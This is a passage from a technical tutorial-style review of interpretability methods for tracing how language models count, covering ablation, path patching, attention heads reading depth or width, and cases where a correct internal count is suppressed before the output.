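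Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two neurons' natural activations together fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. A patch that combines the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is about 1.41 times as far from the centre as the farthest natural points. Such a patch may be harmless, or it may trigger behaviour that ordinary text never does. This is another reason to patch all the neurons in a counting family together.

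### Backups that hide a neuron's role

Ablation can also make an important neuron seem unimportant because another part of the model compensates for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after a whole attention layer was removed, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and noisy.

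As a made-up example, suppose ablating neuron A lowers the model's preference for `]]` by 0.1, and ablating neuron E does the same. If ablating both lowers it by 1.5, then E's effect is 0.1 when A is intact and 1.4 when A is ablated. A researcher who ablated only one neuron at a time would have dismissed both.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this growth to search for backups. Its main test was the name task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

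The method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the normal model and once with the three main heads removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out the backups. The method hasn't been tested on counting neurons, but it needs only two model runs per candidate, so testing every neuron with a promising tuning curve would be practical.

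It is less clear that backups are inactive until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of them are counterweights, which already oppose the main signal in the normal model. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair. In their true/false task, they varied the strength of their intervention on the main neurons and measured 81 later directions, including individual MLP neurons. For 68 of them, the effect changed roughly in proportion to the intervention's strength, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its effect would stay flat and then jump.

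On the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the backups aren't fully inactive, since they contributed 0.57 to the preference before the removal and 1.68 afterwards. Under either explanation, the effect of removing one component understates that component's contribution.

Researchers should therefore test candidate neurons in groups and compare the results with those for random groups of the same size. The group that is enough to produce an answer may also differ from the group that the answer depends on. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested groups of components in a model the size of GPT-2 small, where a component was either an MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Removing thirteen components was enough to change a prediction, but eight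 could produce it with all the others at that position set to zero. Eight random components could not do this for any of the 115 predictions tested.

### A checklist for interpreting the results

The entries apply equally to a neuron, a family of neurons or a subspace, but a result for one doesn't carry over to another.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A probe or tuning curve follows the count | The count is readable there; the model may not use it |
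| Ablation does more harm than the same ablation of random units | The model relies on something in the unit, which may not be the count |
| Ablation does no harm | The model can manage with that replacement value; the value may be a typical count, or a backup may compensate |
| A new probe recovers the count after ablation | The count is still available, so the ablation can't show whether the model needs it |
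| No new linear probe beats chance, and the model loses much more than with random directions | The model needs the removed subspace, though the subspace may also hold other information |
| No new linear probe beats chance, but the model loses nothing | The model doesn't need the count in linear form at that layer |
| Patching in several counts changes the output as predicted, with confounds held fixed | The patched activations can set the count that the model acts on |
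| Patching a direction works, but patching the whole MLP layer doesn't | The patch may have opened a dormant pathway or disturbed a balance; it doesn't show normal use |
| Removing a group does more harm than the sum of its members' effects | The members can partly replace one another, and single ablations understate their roles |

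## Tracing the value into later attention heads

Patching the activation of a counting neuron can show that the output depends on it, but not which later part of the model uses it. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream at one token, and only an attention head can carry that information to a later token. A head can use the vector in its query at the current token, in the key of a token it might attend to, or in the value it copies from that token.

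### Three routes into a head

At position $i$, neuron $n$ adds $a_n(i)\,w_n^{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation for now, a later head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and the score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. The residual stream is a sum, and multiplying by a matrix keeps it a sum, so we can pick out the neuron's part:

$$\text{query side: } \frac{a_n(i)\,(W_Q w_n^{\text{out}})\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{key side: } \frac{a_n(j)\; q_i\cdot (W_K w_n^{\text{out}})}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{value path: } A_{ij}\,a_n(j)\,W_O W_V w_n^{\text{out}} .$$

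The query-side and key-side contributions are numbers that go into an attention score. The value contribution is a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. All three contain the activation times the output vector, so the ambiguous sign of a gated neuron's activation doesn't affect them.

This example uses a text of four tokens, a start token followed by `[`, `[` and `x`, and a neuron whose activation equals the nesting depth. Three made-up heads process the final `x`. Each head's queries and keys have one dimension, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 1.

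- The query head's query is half the neuron's activation at `x`. Its key is 2 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere.
- The key head's query is always 1, and its key is the neuron's activation.
- The value head attends evenly, and its value is the neuron's activation.

| Token | Neuron's activation | Query head: score | Query head: attention | Key head: score | Key head: attention | Value head: attention × value |
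|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| `[` | 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| `[` | 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| `x` | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The query head attends more to opening brackets when the current token is deeper. The key head attends to the deepest tokens, regardless of the current token's depth. The value head outputs 1.25, the average depth so far. Its attention pattern would be the same without the neuron.

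A head may also use the same neuron in both its query and its key. If the query and the key both equal the activation, the score between `x` and the second `[` is 2 × 2 = 4. Removing the neuron from the query, the key, or both lowers the score by 4, so the query-side and key-side contributions can't simply be added. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) avoid this double counting in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by expanding the product into one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. Their parts are learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the algebra is the same for neurons.

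Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so a component usually affects a head's attention only if its contributions differ between tokens. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) therefore measures a component's influence on a head by the standard deviation of its contributions across positions. In the table, the neuron contributes 0, 2, 2 and 0 to the query head's scores, which gives a standard deviation of 1. If every key were 2, the contributions would all be 2 and the neuron would have no effect. Heads with a constant sink, such as the one in the list-depth circuit, are an exception because raising every real token's score together draws attention away from the sink.

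For a family of neurons, the contributions on one side add up, so a researcher can sum each neuron's activation times its output vector and then apply the head's matrices once.

### What normalisation does to the sum

Before a head reads the residual stream, normalisation divides the whole vector by a measure of its size. This divisor depends on everything in the stream, including the neuron's output.

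Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length 2 and the rest of the stream is a perpendicular vector of length 4. The total length is $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.47, so after rescaling to length 1 the neuron's part is 0.45 and the rest is 0.89. If the activation doubles, the neuron's part grows only to 0.71, and the rest shrinks to 0.71 even though nothing else has changed.

Chen and colleagues hold the divisor fixed at its value on the given text. The contributions then add up, but they describe the computation that took place and don't exactly predict the effect of removing the neuron. In the example, removing it would raise the rest from 0.89 to 1.

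A neuron can act mainly by changing the normalisation divisor. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes an MLP neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium whose output vector hardly favours any token over another. Raising its activation made the final normalisation's divisor much larger, which shrank all the model's scores and made its predictions less certain. A neuron with a large output vector could similarly shrink a later head's scores and make its attention more even, while contributing almost nothing to any score directly.

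Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the same activation contributes differently to the attention score at different distances. The calculation therefore has to include the rotation for each pair of tokens.

Contributions are still useful for choosing what to test. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues compared each component's total influence on later heads or MLPs with the damage from cutting that connection. The components were token embeddings, whole heads and whole MLP blocks, not single neurons. Within a layer, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.96. However, in GPT-2 small, heads and MLPs in the first layer scored highly whether or not the text contained the task under study. A depth neuron's contribution should therefore be compared with its contribution on matched text that doesn't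 require tracking depth.

### Changing the neuron for one head only

An ordinary patch changes the neuron's activation for everything downstream. Path patching changes it only on the way to one receiver, such as a particular head's query. The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, sends the output of one attention head to another part of the model. Adapted to a neuron, it has four runs:

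1. Run the model on the original text and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second text and store the neuron's activation there.
3. Run the original text with the neuron's activation from the second text, hold the other attention heads at their stored outputs, and record the receiver's new query, key or value.
4. Run the original text again, replace only that query, key or value, and measure the change in the output.

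In the third run, the original procedure holds attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLPs, so the result includes routes through any MLPs in between. To isolate the direct connection from a neuron to a head, the MLPs have to stay fixed as well. The third run then reduces to a single addition before the head's normalisation,

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \big(a_n' - a_n\big)\,w_n^{\text{out}},$$

where $a_n'$ is the activation from the second text.

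In the four-token example, suppose the final `x` in the second text is at depth 1. An ordinary patch lowers the activation at `x` from 2 to 1 and affects all three heads. The query head's attention to the opening brackets falls from 0.88 to 0.73, the key head's attention to `x` falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and the value head's output falls from 1.25 to 1. If the model's preference for `]]` drops by 0.9, any of the three heads could have caused the drop. If patching only the path to the query head lowers the preference by 0.8, that head's query accounts for most of the effect.

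*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes another ambiguity that path patching can resolve. A neuron might affect the output only through a certain head, or it might do so directly while the head strengthens or weakens the same signal. Ordinary patching of the neuron and the head can give the same results in both cases, but patching the direct path from the neuron to the output has an effect only in the second case.

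*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) works backwards from the output, first finding the heads with the largest direct effect on it and then testing which earlier heads affect those. For list depth, a researcher could start with the heads that favour `]]` over `]` and test only the candidate neurons in earlier layers, since testing every neuron with every head would take too many runs.

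The method works on single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looked for MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium that control how much a head attends to the token at the beginning of the text, which often serves as an attention sink. That token's key is the same for every text, so the model's weights are enough to calculate a score for each neuron and head:

$$h_n = (W_Q w_n^{\text{out}})\cdot k_{\text{start}},$$

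with the output vector rescaled to length 1. The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 was neuron 3594. When the researchers removed this neuron's contribution from the input of that head alone, the head attended less to the start token and its output grew. The neuron thus turns the head down through its query. Nothing in this experiment suggests that the neuron counts, but the same test would suit a depth neuron, with the average key at opening brackets in place of $k_{\text{start}}$.

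Many recent models require more care because several heads share one set of keys and values, so changing a key changes it for all of them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) deals with this in a model that reads images as well as text, in which four heads share each set of keys. It recomputes the scores of one head with the new keys and leaves the other three heads alone. To patch a value, it keeps the attention weights fixed and adds

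$$\sum_{s} \alpha_s\,\big(v_s^{\text{new}} - v_s\big)$$

to the head's output, where $\alpha_s$ is the attention to token $s$. These patches replace the queries, keys and values of whole heads, so they show which route matters but not which neurons supplied the signal.

Other heads can also hide a path's importance. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a learned feature in the keys of selected heads, they had to include 3% to 10% of all the model's heads to get the full effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention patterns are not frozen.

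### Two neurons that close a string

The most complete trace from MLP neurons to a head comes from one of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models. The model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, neuron 985 is positive for both opening tokens, `("` and `('`, while neuron 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`. The two neurons write to separate residual channels, and head 82 in layer 10 uses one for its keys and the other for its values.

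At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. The opening quote has the only large key, so the head attends to it and copies the sign of neuron 460. A positive value leads to a double quote and a negative one to a single quote. Neuron 985 acts only through the key and neuron 460 only through the value, so patching the path from neuron 985 to the head's values should have no effect.

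The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or the point where a part of the model reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could have understood the circuit without examples of the task.

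Neither neuron counts anything, since each responds only to the current token. The description also covers only the researchers' task. The query is constant, so it doesn't give extra weight to the most recent quote. In a text with an earlier `("` and a later `('`, the two keys would be equally strong and the two values would tend to cancel, so the full model presumably needs an additional mechanism to handle ordinary code. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, kept a single meaning across the training data.

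Some evidence suggests that a dense model uses a similar signal. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of an ordinary four-layer model. The sparse model had a similar string-closing circuit. They changed its residual channel for quote type from double to single and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The experiment tested a residual channel and the direction it maps to in the dense model, not an MLP neuron in either model.

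### Heads that compare a count with a width

To predict a line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the length of the current line with the width of earlier lines. The current token encodes the number of characters since the last newline along a curve, and earlier newline tokens encode the widths of the lines they ended. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that use the count in the query and the width in the key.

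To see how such a head works, put both quantities on a circle and let the head's matrices rotate the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters. The score between a token at count $i$ and a newline that ended a line of width $k$ is then

$$s(i,k) = \cos\big(\theta\,(k-i-\epsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. With $\theta = 3^\circ$ and $\epsilon = 8$:

| Line width | Count 20 | Count 42 | Count 50 | Count 72 |
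|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.91 | past the limit |
| 80 | −0.91 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The same head therefore detects the approaching end of a line at either width. If the count and the width were single numbers, the attention score could only be their product, which would keep growing as either increased instead of peaking near the limit.

Gurnee and colleagues found this shift in the weights of the real heads. They trained probes for each count and each width, multiplied the count probes by a head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix, and compared the results. Each count lined up with a slightly larger width in a boundary head, but not in a random head from the same layer.

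A single boundary head gives an ambiguous answer. One of them produced similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. But the heads come in groups of about three with different offsets, so each is most informative over a different range:

| Boundary head | Characters left where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of the three heads' outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these two dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the activation with the average for a different distance changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

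Later in the network, learned features combine this distance with the length of the word the model is about to write. The averages for the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary separated places with a newline from those without, achieving an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

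The inserted `@@` that disrupted Haiku's newline prediction diverts attention in a different set of heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one. These heads help measure line width, so the boundary heads probably received a misleading key and compared it with the count as usual.

The model also made mistakes when asked directly which of two lines was shorter. It tended to pick the line containing `@@`, unless the text after `@@` was longer than the other line. This fits a count that restarts at `@@`. But the inserted characters can also affect other parts of the model, so patching only these heads' attention would be a stronger test.

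Gurnee and colleagues again study learned features, probes and subspaces, and they identify no MLP neuron that supplies the count or the width. Their interventions changed the combined signal from several heads, not one head's query or key. They also didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest or give more weight to recent ones.

### The bracket stack in Pythia-1B

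A November 2026 study by Ji and colleagues covers an ordinary open model that has to choose the right closing bracket. The strings had four bracket types and could be nested up to 16 deep. Ablation, probes, attention patterns and path patching led the researchers to a circuit of 26 components, each a whole attention head or a whole MLP block:

| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 | Encode the current token |
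| 2 | MLPs in layers 1 to 5, one head in layer 1, two in layer 2 | Update a code for the stack of open brackets |
| 3 | Three heads in layer 7, one in layer 9, one in layer 14 | Read the type of bracket that has to close next |
| 4 | MLP in layer 11 | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | Adjust the final prediction, on average against the right answer |

The stack code adds two vectors for each open bracket. One says that a slot in the stack is occupied, and the other gives the type of bracket in it. With $d$ brackets open, the code is

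$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(o_i + e_{i,\,\text{type}(i)}\big),$$

where slot 1 holds the outermost bracket. For `([`, this is $b + o_1 + e_{1,(} + o_2 + e_{2,[}$. The four type vectors in a slot add up to zero, so each slot needs three dimensions for the type and one for occupancy, and six slots take up 24 dimensions. The depth is the number of occupied slots, so the same code holds both a running count and the types of the open brackets.

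Ji and colleagues removed this 24-dimensional subspace from the outputs of the eight components in stage 2. On new strings, the model's accuracy at closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses something in the subspace, but not that it uses the depth, because the task requires the type of the innermost open bracket and the removal deletes types and occupancy together. Removing only the occupancy vectors, or patching them from a text with a different depth, would directly test whether the model uses depth.

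The accuracy figures count an answer as right only if the correct closing bracket is the most likely of all tokens. In 77% of its errors, the unmodified model predicted an opening bracket, which is usually legal. It ranked the right closing bracket above the other three in 86% of cases. After the removal, the model kept 37% of its original preference for the right closing bracket over a randomly chosen wrong one, so some of the information remained.

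A probe for the outermost bracket's type gave a similar result. Removing the stack code from only the five MLPs lowered the probe's accuracy at layer 5 from 79% to 45%. The researchers kept the original probe, so a new one might have recovered more.

Path patching and other tests suggested which heads read the stack code. In a separate experiment on one of them, head 1 in layer 14, Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching opening bracket with one from the same position in another string, where the bracket had a different type. The head's average attention to that position fell from 0.18 to 0.06. The rotary encoding can't explain the drop because the position was the same, so the head must use some of the key's content. That content may include depth as well as type, since two strings can have different depths at the same position.

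The list of reading heads is less definite than the table suggests. A longer list includes eleven heads, and for two of the five main ones, ablating the head on its own slightly improved the model's preference for the right bracket on strings with two bracket types. Together, the token, stack, position and answer subspaces preserved 76% of the model's original preference on strings with four bracket types, so about a quarter depended on something else. The account doesn't identify any individual MLP neurons. Finding them would mean searching layers 1 to 5 for neurons whose output vectors lie largely in the stack subspace, and then patching their paths to the reading heads. Ji and colleagues identified the circuit on artificial strings, not natural code.

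### Why an attention pattern can mislead

Attention patterns alone can miss a head's contribution to the bracket task, so they can't replace these calculations. The layer-14 head in Pythia-1B gave its highest attention to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, the one that must be closed next, in only 17.6% of cases, averaged over distances of 2 to 24 tokens. Yet removing the part of its output that points towards closing brackets lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

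Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show mathematically why the pattern can say so little. They studied strings with several bracket types and a limit on depth, and two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each token's type and depth. A matched pair of brackets shouldn't affect what comes next, so its contributions to the second layer's attention have to cancel:

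$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

where $s$ is a bracket's attention score and $v$ its value vector, leaving out a part that normalisation removes. The scores themselves can be almost anything. If the closing bracket gets the same attention as the opening one, its value has to be the exact opposite. If it gets twice as much, an opposite value half as long does the job.

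In particular, even attention is enough. After a start token and `([]`, the two square brackets cancel, and the head's output is

$$\tfrac14\big(v_{\text{start}} + v_{(} + v_{[} - v_{[}\big) = \tfrac14\big(v_{\text{start}} + v_{(}\big).$$

Only the unmatched `(` remains, and the MLP can compute that `)` is the right closing bracket. A plot of the attention would show four equal weights but would not show the bracket structure. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can handle strings of any length, and models they trained with attention fixed this way were more than 99% accurate.

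Ordinary training also produced very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All of the models closed brackets correctly at least 97% of the time on similar strings. To compare two models, the researchers added up the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. Across 40 random starting points, this sum averaged 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. Most of the patterns didn't single out the last unmatched bracket.

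These results come from tiny models trained only on brackets, and some attention patterns may still be informative. When Wen and colleagues gave the models the type and depth of each bracket directly, in one particular form, the average difference between trained models fell to 0.24. The models with varied patterns also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so some of the variety may come from imperfect solutions.

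Even when an attention pattern is easy to interpret, how much a token contributes to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In a typical GPT-2 medium head, the start token contributes about 1/19 as much as an average token with the same attention weight. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the start token may therefore get more of its output from the other 10%.

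## Models that hold the right count and still give the wrong answer

Language models sometimes miscount even though a probe can read the right number from their residual stream. The error can arise at four stages, and it makes sense to check them in order:

| Fault | What the measurements look like |
|---|---|
| The model never forms the count | No probe beats the token and position baselines, at any layer or token |
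| It forms the count imprecisely | A probe's predictions rise with the true count but are often off by one or more |
| It does not pass the count on | A probe reads the exact count, but the right number never becomes the leading answer |
| Other parts outweigh it | The right number leads at some layer, or in some parts' contributions, and then loses |

The dilution errors in Gao and colleagues' list-depth circuit belong in the second row, because the residual channel itself had the wrong value.

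To tell the last two faults apart, researchers need to know which answer the model favours partway through. The output matrix has a row $u_t$ for each token $t$, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with the final residual stream after normalisation. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The calculation also splits by component, since the right number's lead over a wrong one is

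$$\text{lead} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})\cdot h_c ,$$

where $h_c$ is the vector that component $c$ (a head, a neuron or a whole MLP block) adds at the answer token, and $s$ is the normalisation divisor. If three components contribute 1.0, 0.4 and −2.0 to the sum, the model gives the wrong answer even though two of the three favour the right one.

Researchers have to score the probe on the prompts that the model gets wrong, because easy prompts could account for the probe's overall accuracy. Even then, a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is easy to overinterpret. *RepProbe* (2026) reports that in video models that count repeated actions, a linear probe on the final layer read the count far more accurately than the models answered. But the probe had 1,000 labelled clips to learn that one task, while the output matrix has to score every token in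 the vocabulary.

### Counts that are imprecise or don't reach the answer

Current models still lose count of identical items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested 205 models on strings of one repeated symbol. Among the counting limits it could establish, the median was 50 items and none exceeded 627. The limit also depends on the symbols used. One model could count the letter `a` up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

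In the study's six open-weight models, a probe on an early layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time below the model's limit. Above the limit, its predictions were no longer exact. They still rose with the true count, but in five of the models only 0.3 to 0.5 times as steeply. The models may hold an imprecise count above the limit, but the shallower slopes could also come from the probes, which were fitted below the limit and can flatten outside their training range. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, and it predicted about 9.9 for every longer list. A probe also trained on longer lists could read the count for most of them.

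A count can also be readable in a place where the model doesn't use it. In all six models, changing the direction from which the count can be read at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect on the answer. Copying the whole final-layer state from another prompt carried over that prompt's answer, so the answer must depend on other directions. The earlier experiment could shift the answers of three models, but only when the intervention covered all the item tokens from the middle layers onward.

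Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, looked for the failure between the count and the output matrix. In Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M, probes predicted the number of animals in a passage with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The probe directions were nearly perpendicular to the output rows for the digits, with absolute cosines of at most 0.032. That alone isn't a fault, because later layers can convert the count into other directions.

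Repairing the model reveals more about where the fault lies. In Qwen3-8B, retraining only the output matrix's rows for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the answer had to be a digit, but the retrained model never answered correctly when it could write anything. Adding small trained weights to the attention heads' queries and values raised accuracy in free answers from 7.2% to about 96%, which suggests that much of the fault lies before the output matrix. But training can also teach a model a new way to count, so this improvement doesn't prove that the model only needed a better way to pass its original count to the output.

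### Ten apples

In a May 2026 study, Venkatesh traced the error to particular MLP blocks. In the main prompt, the model has to count how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 10. Yet a linear probe could predict the count in all five models, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 at the layers where the three failing models settled on their wrong answers.

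In Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens gave 10 as the leading number before the MLP block in layer 26 and 14 after it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the block in layer 14 changed the leading number from 12 to 8. Venkatesh then set each block's output to zero, and in the larger model also tried replacing it with its average on lists of different words:

| Apples in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 at zero | 3B, layer 26 at zero | 3B, layer 26 at average |
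|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The last column is the best evidence that a block was hiding a usable count, since the answers roughly follow the list's length up to 12. The average came from prompts whose right answer is 10, so it may bias the answers towards 10, but this wouldn't explain why they rise with the list's length. In the 1B model, removing the block corrected no wrong answers and made the only right one wrong.

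Venkatesh concludes that the blocks overwrite a correct count. The logit lens results only partly support this. Before the block in the 1B model, the leading number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples, and before layer 26 in the 3B model it was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12. The exact count hadn't become the leading answer when these blocks acted, so the models seem to have the third fault as well as the fourth. The probe results are also less certain than the $R^2$ suggests. They come from 13 prompts in which the list got longer as the count rose, so the probes may have read position instead of the count.

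The error depends on the format. With commas, newlines or vertical bars between the apples, the 3B model answered correctly, and the layer-26 block pushed towards the right number instead of the wrong one. Those separators didn't help the 1B model, but it answered correctly when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0. These results concern whole MLP blocks, not single neurons.

### Counting letters

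Datta, Marreddy and colleagues gave a similar account of letter counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026). They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Larger and instruction-tuned versions had much the same problem.

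In Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes read the count of letters within a single token with above 90% accuracy in the first layers, and their accuracy was above 80% at the word's last token. It fell below 80% at the prompt's last token, where the model has to answer. Some of the information was lost by then, but the count was often still readable when the model answered wrongly.

To find where the right answer lost out, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap

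$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{right answer}).$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP block widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9, and the last layer's MLP block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block produced almost all of the late effect, about 7.5 points.

These averages cover only prompts that the model got wrong, about 100 per model. The wrong answer always finishes ahead on these prompts, so some layer must have widened the gap. The last layers might strengthen whichever answer is already ahead, and running the same analysis on correct answers would test this. Activation patching gave some independent support for late suppression, since copying one late attention head's output from a clean prompt weakened Qwen2.5-3B's preference for the right answer. The evidence is still stronger for early encoding than for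 late suppression.

### Reliable and unreliable parts in closing parentheses

The most detailed study of competing components, *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, July 2025), examines individual attention heads and MLP neurons. It covers seven models from 2019 to 2023, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and four tasks, which require one, two, three or four closing parentheses, always as a single token. In a typical prompt, the comment `#print the string 454` comes before the unfinished line `print(str(str(454`, and the correct next token is `)))`.

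The researchers projected each component's output onto the vocabulary to see which of the four closing tokens it raised most. They called a component accurate on a task if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time. All the models scored 99% or 100% on the two easier tasks, so the table gives their accuracy only on the harder ones:

| Model | Three closers | Four closers | Heads accurate on one task | Heads on two or more | Neurons on one task | Neurons on two |
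|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

Most of the accurate components worked on only one task, and many promoted wrong closing tokens along with the right one. Rai and colleagues call the few that worked across tasks "sound mechanisms" and the others "faulty mechanisms". They argue that a model makes an error when the faulty mechanisms outweigh the sound ones.

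Attention head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b is the best example of a sound mechanism. It favoured the right token almost every time on all four tasks, while the full model averaged 96%. The repair method, RASTEER, ranks components first by the number of tasks on which they are accurate, then by how reliably and selectively they promote the right token. It multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, using the same components for every task.

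Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both harder tasks. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small on the task with four closers. Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general coding. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, CodeLlama-7b fell from 30.5% to 29.9% and Llama2-7b rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

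In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening the ten best heads gave about 100% accuracy with four closing brackets, but also strengthening five heads that act at earlier tokens cut this to 4%. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads was enough for about 100% accuracy, so the model can reach the answer in more than one way.

Strengthening MLP neurons did little or nothing, especially in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening sixty neurons had no effect on the three-closer task, while strengthening five attention heads was enough to raise accuracy from 0% to 100%. Strengthening heads and neurons together was no better than strengthening heads alone.

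No neuron was accurate on more than two tasks, and the arithmetic explains why. A neuron's direct contribution to the score of token $t$ is

$$a_n\,(u_t \cdot w_n^{\text{out}}).$$

Only the activation $a_n$ changes from prompt to prompt. A positive activation always favours the same closing token, and a negative one always favours the token at the other extreme. For example, the activation of neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b averages −1.04 when one closing parenthesis is needed, which raises `)`, and 1.29 when four are needed, which raises `))))`. But the positive activation also raises `)))`, because the neuron's output vector favours both of the longer tokens.

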